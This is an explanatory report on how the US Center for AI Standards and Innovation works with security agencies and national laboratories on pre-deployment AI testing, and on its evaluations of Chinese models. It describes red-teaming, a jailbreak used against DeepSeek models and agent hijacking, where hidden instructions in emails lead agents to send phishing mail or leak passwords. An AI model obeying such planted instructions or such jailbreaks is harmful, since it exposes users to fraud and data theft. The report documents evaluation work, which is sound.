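# How CAISI works with US defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on AI evaluation

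## The AI Safety Institute and the TRAINS Taskforce, 2023 to 2024

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models, mainly for risks to national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian science agency that works mainly on measurement and technical standards. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary renamed it and changed its mission. CAISI relies on the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies for the secret knowledge, staff with security clearances and computers suitable for classified material that some of this testing requires. The terms of that cooperation took shape in 2024, mostly in an October presidential memorandum and the November announcement of an interagency taskforce.

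### A new office inside NIST

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an order on AI, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan its own tools for testing whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats. The White House assigned this work before it had settled how the two efforts would fit together.

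Two days later the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up an institute within NIST to carry out its share of the work, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". Congress passed no law to create the institute. The Center for AI Policy warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the department had created it by an administrative act and could shrink or abolish it the same way. The institute was also short of money. It got $10 million for fiscal 2024, a year in which NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025).

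It also had no power to compel anyone. "We're not a regulatory organization," its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the think tank CSIS. Biden's order did require companies to report their safety tests on the largest models, but Kelly said that authority belonged to a different Commerce bureau, which in July 2024 had not yet finished the rules. CAISI relied on voluntary cooperation, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models.

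### What the testing consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers can run again on each new model to compare it with others. Red-teaming is less predictable. Biden's order defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The testers usually play the attacker and try different approaches until one works, which can reveal problems that nobody had thought to test for.

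Pre-deployment testing means doing either of these before a model's release, while the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Kelly stressed that CAISI would choose models by their capabilities as well as the computing power used to train them, since smaller models were already matching larger ones on scientific tests.

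### Why a standards agency needs secret help

When a tester asks a model how to solve a problem in nuclear weapon design, a fluent answer might be correct, might contain an error that would delay a weapon-builder by years, or might repeat what is already in any physics library. A tester who does not know how real weapons work cannot tell which, and US law keeps much of that knowledge secret in a special category, Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

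The test itself must then be kept secret too. A good list of questions shows which problems a designer finds hard, and a marked answer sheet confirms which guesses were right, so both have to stay on classified computers. The model has to run there as well, which means its developer must agree to put a copy of a very valuable product on government-approved machines.

In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal, ran such a test directly with Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff had been red-teaming the company's Claude models since April, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company did not disclose the findings.

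Anthropic later described how awkward the exchange had been. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, written at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read. To protect its users' data, Anthropic invented hundreds of test prompts, ran them through a filter built from the list, and sent NNSA the results to check. The filter worked, but Anthropic saw only a curated extract of what the red team knew. Civilian officials without the right clearances would be in much the same position.

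Much AI testing doesn't require help from other agencies. For example, a competent engineer with an ordinary computer can check whether a model finds flaws in published software. It is harder to judge whether the same model would speed up a serious attack on a defended network. Kelly said that CAISI was drawing on the "defense-intelligence community" for cyber expertise and on the health, energy and homeland security departments for expertise on biological risks.

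The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department covers joint work on safe and secure AI, with NNSA taking part for Energy and NIST for Commerce. It allows the Energy Department's national laboratories to give CAISI technical support, as ExecutiveGov's *Energy, Commerce Departments Partner on R&D for Safe AI Use* reported. The two departments signed it during 2024 but did not announce it until October 30, six days after Biden issued a much broader set of instructions.

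### The October 2024 memorandum

Biden gave those instructions in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25. The memorandum made CAISI the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing and put it in charge of unclassified tests before release. Agencies with secret expertise were to build up classified testing at the same time. The table shows how the work was divided, with dates counted from October 24, 2024.

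| Who | Risk area | Task and deadline | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models acting autonomously; nuclear risk excluded | Test at least two frontier models before release: 180 days (April 22, 2025) | Unclassified |
| National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber threats | Develop rapid, systematic testing: 120 days (February 21, 2025) | Classified |
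| Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Nuclear and radiological | Seek to develop rapid testing: 120 days (February 21, 2025). Complete initial evaluations of a frontier model: 180 days (April 22, 2025) | Classified and unclassified |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and CAISI jointly | Chemical and biological | Write a roadmap for future evaluations: 210 days (May 22, 2025) | Roadmap for classified tests |
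| Energy Department | Chemical and biological | Set up a pilot project with expertise and facilities: 270 days (July 21, 2025) | Classified |
| Homeland Security | Chemical and biological | Supply threat information, judge whether proposed tests are feasible and help interpret results: ongoing | Support for classified tests |
| Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Critical infrastructure | Continue its duties in applying CAISI's guidance: ongoing | None specified |

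CAISI and the security agencies divide the work differently for each risk. CAISI and the NSA evaluate the same cyber risks at different levels of secrecy. The Energy Department handles testing for nuclear risks at every level. For chemical and biological weapons, CAISI could begin unclassified work at once, but the only step set out for classified work was to write a roadmap. The roadmap had to address, among other things, how to keep other countries from mistaking a test of weapons knowledge for the development of weapons.

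Biden gave the Energy Department the most detailed orders. It had to build automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model into a secure facility quickly. Once NNSA had a model at the right classification level, it had 30 days to finish initial evaluations of the model as delivered and, where appropriate, of versions modified to perform better. Testing modified versions matters because a thief or a hostile government might retrain a model before using it.

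Every agency that tested AI systems for safety had to share its results with CAISI within 30 days of finishing. CAISI would be the main channel for telling a developer about a serious danger and what to do about it. But the duty to share was subject to the rules protecting classified information, so an agency could comply and still leave CAISI with little to pass on. CAISI and the Energy Department also had to report to the President at least once a year, through the national security adviser, but they did not have to publish those reports.

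CAISI's remit did not cover the government's own use of AI. It was up to the Pentagon to assess whether a model was fit for a military system.

It was less clear who would coordinate the chemical and biological work. Within days of the memorandum, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, presented slides listing CAISI's new tasks, which included coordinating with other agencies on classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Locascio, *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, 2024). The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes that department as coordinating assessments of chemical and biological threats across the government. Both descriptions are consistent with the memorandum, under which three agencies share the job and none of them leads.

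The arrangement was weaker than its many deadlines suggest. Developers could refuse to take part, and the order for CAISI to test two models applied only "subject to private sector cooperation". The White House attached no money, so all of the work depended on congressional appropriations. The earliest testing deadline fell a month after January 20, 2025, when Donald Trump, who had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, would take office. Trump did not rescind the memorandum until June 2026, through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

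### The founding of TRAINS

On November 20, 2024, NIST announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, with CAISI as chair. At the time, officials from nine national governments and the European Union were gathering in San Francisco, where the United States was hosting the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes.

NIST presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out the October memorandum, but the memorandum's public text contains no order to create it. Biden ordered interagency groups on buying AI, recruiting AI specialists and the AI that agencies run on their own secret systems, but none for testing frontier models. CAISI had instructions to coordinate with half a dozen agencies but no standing body in which to do it until TRAINS was created.

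The first members, as NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists them, came from four departments besides Commerce:

- the Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the military's use of AI, and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
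- the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency of the Department of Health and Human Services

The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia design and maintain US nuclear weapons, so the taskforce could draw on the people best able to judge a model's answers in that field. The NSA was the only intelligence agency on NIST's list, which omitted the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. NIST expected the membership to grow, and it later did.

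The subject areas were nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities", and others could be added. The military item had no counterpart among the risks that Biden had divided up a month earlier, and NIST did not explain what such a test would measure.

Members were to contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources to joint work on new evaluation methods and benchmarks, national security risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. In December, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named the two researchers who would represent it. One of them, the psychologist Jessica Baweja, expected the taskforce to let specialists evaluate models before release and work out "what risks, if any, the models might present to the public".

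NIST's announcement gave no budget or staff numbers, and it cited no law or charter that would let the chair require anything of the other members, some of them far larger and better funded than CAISI. NIST also did not explain how the group would choose models, where the tests would run, who would see the results, or what would happen if two agencies disagreed about a danger. It set no timetable and no duty to publish. Some secrecy is unavoidable in this work, but a budget or a rule for settling disagreements need not be secret. The October memorandum fills some of these gaps by specifying who tests what and who talks to developers. Otherwise, an outsider in late 2024 could learn who had joined and what they hoped to do, but very little about how they would do it.

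Reporters at the time worried more about whether the taskforce would last. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* noted that Trump's plan to repeal Biden's executive order put CAISI's own future in doubt. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that trade groups representing OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta were pressing Congress to fund the office and make it permanent. But Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Senate committee with a say over AI policy, was a vocal critic of Biden's order. Congress had still not authorized CAISI in law when the new administration took over.

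## The June 2025 directive and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office but did not close the AI Safety Institute. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a revised list of tasks. Seven weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan, which names CAISI in seventeen proposed actions, most of them shared with security agencies. The two documents gave CAISI more work but no authority over the agencies whose help it needed.

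### Lutnick's statement

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is a short press release. It makes CAISI the AI industry's main contact in the government for testing and research, much as Biden's October 2024 memorandum had done, and sets six tasks:

- write guidelines on AI security and help industry develop voluntary standards, together with the rest of NIST
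- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security
- assess the capabilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave) in adversaries' AI
- coordinate with other agencies to develop evaluation methods and conduct evaluations and assessments
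- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments, and work for US dominance of international AI standards

Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Biden's memorandum had assigned it those subjects as well as models acting autonomously, which Lutnick did not mention. The testing Biden assigned to CAISI had included nothing like the two tasks on adversaries' AI.

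Lutnick directed CAISI to coordinate with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the US intelligence agencies. The three departments were founding members of the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA was the only intelligence agency among the founders, but Lutnick's directive covers all of them, including the CIA. OSTP, a policy office with no laboratories of its own, was not a founding member.

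Lutnick did not mention the taskforce, and he left out its only medical member, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), although biosecurity was one of his three examples. Leaving out the NIH seems to have had little effect, since it was still on the list of taskforce members that NIST (2026) showed to its advisory committee in March 2026.

The task includes both developing evaluation methods with other agencies and conducting assessments with them. Joint assessments are much harder to arrange. To develop a method, the agencies decide in advance what to ask a model, how to grade its answers and what score should cause alarm. A chemist at a national laboratory could help write such a test without ever using the model, and CAISI could then run it.

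To assess a model together, both agencies need access to it, so the developer has to let a second agency handle its product. If the test questions are secret, the agencies also need cleared staff and classified computers. They then have to agree on how dangerous the model is, or decide whose assessment goes to the developer and the White House.

Lutnick did not say who would lead a shared assessment. He put CAISI in charge of "unclassified evaluations", so another agency would presumably lead a classified one. NIST promised "joint" risk assessments when it announced the taskforce in 2024, but Lutnick's wording could also describe agencies running separate tests and comparing results afterwards.

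### What a Commerce secretary can order

Lutnick can instruct CAISI because it belongs to his department. He has no authority over the Pentagon, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or the intelligence agencies, whose heads answer to the President. The coordination task therefore requires CAISI to seek the other agencies' help, but they may refuse. The press release opens with "Under the direction of President Trump", a phrase NIST (2025) repeated a week later, but the release cites no presidential order or law.

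That left consent and presidential orders as the basis for cooperation. The Commerce and Energy departments had already put some of that consent in writing in their 2024 agreement. The main presidential order was still Biden's October 2024 memorandum, which Trump left in place until June 2026. So in the summer of 2025, the firmest instructions behind CAISI's work with the NSA and the nuclear weapons laboratories came from the previous administration. The memorandum's last deadline for setting up classified testing fell on July 21, two days before the Action Plan appeared.

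CAISI's own position was no more secure. FedScoop noted in June 2026 that it still had no formal authorization from Congress. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks and partner agencies, with "SI" in place of "AI". That November the Associated Press reported, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), that an informal reporting line from the center's staff to a White House office had raised concerns about the center's independence.

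### The Action Plan's tasks for CAISI

Trump called for an AI plan in a January 2025 executive order. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* credits the plan to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios; the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, acting as national security adviser. The table covers every action in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that names CAISI.

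| Task | Lead | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | Developers; agencies with expertise in cyber risks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons |
| Assess adversaries' AI for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence, and compare it with US systems | CAISI | "National security agencies" |
| Build and update national security evaluations (listed twice, the second time under biosecurity) | None named | CAISI, "national security agencies", research institutions |
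| Recruit leading AI researchers | None named | NIST and CAISI, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies |
| Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | None named | Intelligence agencies, Energy, CAISI, National Security Council, OSTP |
| Help US developers protect their AI from hackers, insiders and other threats | Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and other intelligence bodies | US developers |
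| Write standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, and NIST including CAISI | Industry, federally funded research centers |
| Set up a center for sharing AI threat information across critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | CAISI, Office of the National Cyber Director |
| Publish an intelligence-community standard for assuring that AI is reliable and secure | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Defense, CAISI |
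| Revise CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents so that agencies' security chiefs consult CAISI and others | None named | CISA's playbooks; CAISI and other agencies as consultants |
| Hold a hackathon for academics to test AI systems | None named | Defense, Energy, CAISI, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation, universities |
| Research how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them withstand attack | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | CAISI, National Science Foundation |
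| Bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity industries |
| Publish guidance for agencies running their own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | None named |
| Hold meetings on building evaluations at least twice a year | CAISI | Federal agencies, researchers |
| Test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | CAISI | None named |

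NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* gives the total as "seventeen taskings", which matches the plan if the repeated item counts twice. Of those seventeen, thirteen involve defense, energy, homeland security or intelligence bodies. The other four are the incident-response standards, the evaluation guidance, the regular meetings and the tests of Chinese political bias.

The AI Action Plan names the departments that should organize a hackathon, but it leaves the evaluation of frontier models to CAISI and unnamed agencies with "relevant expertise". It does not mention the NSA, the National Nuclear Security Administration or TRAINS. CAISI could therefore choose its partners, but no particular department would be accountable if the help never came. The biosecurity item repeats the plan's general sentence on building evaluations word for word and names no health agency.

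The plan also makes it less clear who is responsible for nuclear risks. Biden had left testing AI models for these risks to the Energy Department, but the Action Plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating national security risks, including those from nuclear and radiological weapons. CAISI would still need the Energy Department's classified knowledge for such tests. In practice, CAISI seems not to have worked on nuclear risks, since NIST's March 2026 account of its national security tests covers only cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

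Several other tasks concern attacks on AI systems and the companies that build them. The threat-information center would follow an existing model in which companies in one industry, such as banking, warn each other about attacks. Homeland Security would run it, with CAISI as a technical partner. CAISI and two of the government's largest departments share the lead on protecting developers from spies and thieves, and the White House did not divide the work among them.

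### Legal force, money and deadlines

The White House called every item in the plan a "recommended policy action", and the introduction carries the names of the plan's three authors, not Trump's signature. Officials have since used stronger terms. CAISI refers to "taskings", and NIST described the work of its AI Consortium, a group of outside organizations, as "mandated by" the plan. But NIST's March 2026 slides refer to "over 90 recommended" actions, and the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), also mostly uses "recommends".

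Biden's memorandum gave named agencies orders with deadlines. The Action Plan contains no comparable orders, though an agency head has good reason to follow a published White House plan, whatever its legal status.

Trump signed three executive orders on other parts of the plan the day it was released. They covered political neutrality in the AI that agencies buy, exports of US AI technology and permits for data centers, but not frontier testing. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, singled out the section on evaluating frontier models for praise, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on executive orders and on what agencies did. The order on classified cyber testing came in June 2026, almost a year after the plan, and gave the NSA the central role.

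The twice-yearly meetings are CAISI's only task with a schedule. White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), but the plan sets no such deadline.

The plan also provides no money for CAISI's tasks. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. The institute had received about the same amount two years earlier, when it had fewer duties. The 2026 money has to cover CAISI's own staff and computers, so its partners would probably have to pay for most of their share of any joint testing. Kratsios, one of the plan's authors, told a House hearing in January 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit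 from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million a year for three years. In either case, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

### From "safety" to "standards"

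Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. He said that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But CAISI had never regulated anyone, so it had no rules for the announcement to lift.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion article published the next day, called the language "somewhat contradictory" because Lutnick promised to free innovators from national security standards and also to use those standards to keep their systems secure. The two promises are compatible if CAISI measures security and leaves companies free to ignore the results. This was already the arrangement under Biden, and it offers little protection against a developer that ignores them.

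Many supporters of the old institute were content with the new one. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) saw the change as a further sign that the administration put innovation first, but noted that testing and guidance would continue. Groups with different politics approved of the Action Plan. The free-market R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* endorsed its emphasis on evaluating frontier models, and researchers at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, welcomed its proposals on incident response and on securing military AI.

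The case for continuity is strong on cyber, chemical and biological risks, which CAISI continued to test. It is weaker on models that act autonomously. The Action Plan addresses these mainly through research, in the DARPA program on controlling AI systems, and CAISI has no explicit instruction to test for autonomous behavior. CAISI was also given political work. It campaigns against foreign regulation and checks Chinese models for propaganda, which may make it harder to persuade other countries that its measurements are neutral.

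Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argued in 2026 that the center had the right expertise but "lacks money, authority and influence". Transformer reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, even though the decision formally belonged to CAISI's parent department.

NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, 2026, calls CAISI's seventeen taskings "as important as ever". One of them was to make recruiting leading AI researchers a priority, but none of the six teams listed there, including those for cyber and for chemistry and biology, was hiring.

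## Joint testing by CAISI, the agencies and the national laboratories, mid-2025 to May 2026

For its new tasks, CAISI needed access to developers' models and experts from other agencies. By May 2026 it had agreements with five leading US companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Far less is public about what the other agencies did. Most of CAISI's published test results concern Chinese models that anyone can download, and its announcements of those results name no US security agency or national laboratory as a partner.

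### Agreements with five developers

CAISI renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that CAISI's agreements with developers cover tests before a model's release, further assessment afterwards and other research.

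The news article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration did not disclose the terms. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long before a release CAISI gets a model, whether a company may hold one back, or what the renegotiation changed for Anthropic and OpenAI. Lutnick's directive calls for voluntary agreements, so a company could presumably leave its agreement.

### How a test works

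Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers learn that its safeguards worked, but not whether it could have written the program for someone who bypassed them.

CAISI described one such arrangement in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model that includes scores for US models for comparison. The US models had safeguards built into the model, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, and separate safeguards around it, such as filters that screen for dangerous content. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without the separate safeguards. The built-in safeguards stayed in place, so the scores may understate what a thief could get from a stolen copy by retraining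 it.

CAISI sent its questions to the US models through cloud services, so it did not need copies of their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. For longer tasks it ran each model as an agent, which can use software tools, look at the results and try again. CAISI capped the amount of text a model could process on each task. The limit for its hacking puzzles was one million "weighted tokens". Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. Each token the model wrote counted as one, each new token it read counted as 0.23, and every token it read, including repeats, added another 0.02. The cap makes models easier to compare, but a well-funded attacker could let a model work for longer.

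NIST announced in May 2026 that evaluators from other agencies "may participate" in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that TRAINS itself would evaluate the models, but NIST's wording gives that job to CAISI and makes the other agencies' participation optional. "Participate" also covers anything from running an attack on a model to commenting on a list of questions.

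The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". NIST did not explain what would cause a test to move into one, who would decide, or whether this had ever happened. Such a test would need the model on an approved system, as in the Energy Department's 2024 test of Claude, so the cloud arrangement would not be enough.

NIST also did not name the recipients of the results. It said that the agreements support voluntary product improvements and a "clear understanding in government" of what AI can do. This implies that developers and some officials outside CAISI receive at least some of the findings. NIST did not mention any requirement for developers to fix problems or delay releases.

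### Forty evaluations and few public results

Some of the 40 evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased in May 2026. NIST did not list the models or say how many tests involved another agency. The total is good evidence that companies were giving CAISI access to their models, but it provides almost no information about cooperation within the government.

NIST's list of the center's publications includes a pre-release test that the center ran jointly with the UK's AI institute before the center was renamed CAISI in 2025. The model evaluations it lists from later years are all of Chinese models. Most of CAISI's public figures for recent US models come from the comparison columns of those evaluations.

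CAISI's GLM-5.2 report includes scores on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 percent. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the test. A civilian office could therefore produce a useful measure of hacking ability without secret material, although the measure does not cover attacks on defended networks.

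### The growth of TRAINS

The taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to an update that NIST added to its 2024 announcement the day before it published the new agreements. The update does not name the new agencies. The size of the increase also depends on how NIST counts, because the summary of the original announcement names six bodies, or eight if the Pentagon's AI office and CISA are counted separately.

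In the same announcement, NIST promised joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The update reports the larger membership but no completed exercise, and it gives no example of a test that required more than one agency. Secrecy may explain some of these omissions, but an agency can say that it held an exercise without revealing the questions, as the Energy Department and Anthropic showed when their nuclear testing became public.

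CAISI has been more open about its agreement with a civilian agency, the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of the government. NIST lists the memorandum among its publications. Under the agreement, CAISI is to support the evaluation of AI models when the government buys them for USAi, a service that gives federal agencies access to AI.

### The national laboratories and direct testing by the Energy Department

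Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the ten Energy Department laboratories in TRAINS, described its plans in some detail. Its second representative, Nathan Hodas, leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. He told PNNL that the taskforce could explore the strengths and weaknesses of new AI "to inform which safeguards may be needed". His colleague Jessica Baweja, the psychologist, also leads the AI literacy group in the laboratory's AI center. In 2024 the center supported the development of an AI literacy project for an information-sharing platform that several national laboratories use.

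The two could help CAISI understand how models work and how people use them. PNNL did not promise help with secret weapons knowledge, although other laboratories on the list have plenty of it. Its article dates from December 2024, a month after the taskforce began, and describes only what the researchers hoped to do. The public record shows that all ten laboratories joined TRAINS and what they intended to do there, but it contains no test results credited to their work in the taskforce.

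The Energy Department's work without CAISI is better documented. When its nuclear security arm, the NNSA, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, CAISI had no agreement with the company and TRAINS did not exist. That work led to a filter for nuclear conversations, in which CAISI has no known part.

The NNSA's work with Anthropic therefore does not show that CAISI can call on the Energy Department's nuclear weapons experts. The Energy and Commerce departments' 2024 agreement allows the laboratories to support CAISI, but there is no public example of them helping it test an AI model for nuclear risks.

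### Published evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI needs no agreement to test most leading Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. It can download a model, run it on rented computers and publish the scores without revealing a US company's secrets. The table shows five of these evaluations, including two from after May 2026.

| Models and developer | Published | Comparison with US models | Partners credited |
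|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | September 30, 2025 | Best US model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks | Academic institutions and "other federal agencies", for some private benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | December 12, 2025 | Scored 40.0 percent on the hacking benchmark Cybench; GPT-5 scored 73.5 | None |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | May 1, 2026 | About eight months behind | No government partner |
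| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | July 17, 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No government partner |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 23, 2026 | Completed 17 of 32 steps of a simulated attack on average; the best US models completed 28.5 | UK AI Security Institute |

For the first evaluation, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the widest gaps were in security. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

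CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on leading US models. In a simulation, some sent phishing emails or passed on users' passwords. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

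Commerce Secretary Lutnick drew a broad conclusion from these results, calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The evidence is strongest for businesses that download one of these models and give it access to email or passwords without adding protections. It is weaker for DeepSeek's own online service, which may have extra filters. CAISI warned in its GLM-5.2 report that testing a developer's own service might give different results, especially on security.

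NIST's December report, *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, calls the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Some of the scores were more favorable to Kimi. The two models tied on Cybench, but Kimi scored 50.5 percent on the other cyber benchmark, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7. On one of the two mathematics tests, Kimi had the best score of any model in the comparison, including GPT-5.

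The Chinese models' censorship varied by language. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects, its answers matched about 26 percent of the party's talking points if the questions were in Chinese and 7 percent if they were in English. Few people were using the model, though. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the main model-sharing site as DeepSeek's R1 had a month after its own release.

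### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI's most disputable number is the eight-month lag it found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own tests put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI got this result with item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them: p = 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). CAISI fits these values to all the scores at once, then converts ability to a points scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task,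 GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

A single ability score hides a lot of variation, however. V4 Pro was within four percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests and within six on both science tests. It fell far behind on three others:

- hacking puzzles, 32 percent against 71
- translating software into another programming language, 44 against 78
- abstract visual puzzles, 46 against 79

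The result therefore depends heavily on which tests CAISI includes and how it weights them. CAISI gave equal weight to five subject areas, so V4 Pro's one cyber benchmark counted as much as its three mathematics benchmarks combined. CAISI also estimated the model's cyber score from only some of the 285 puzzles.

CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, which counters the suspicion that it picked tests on which DeepSeek would do badly. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Two of the tests on which V4 Pro did badly use questions that are not public, so it is less likely that any model saw the answers in training, but outsiders cannot repeat those tests. CAISI's figure seems more trustworthy than DeepSeek's, since DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, but "eight months" is more precise than the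 evidence allows.

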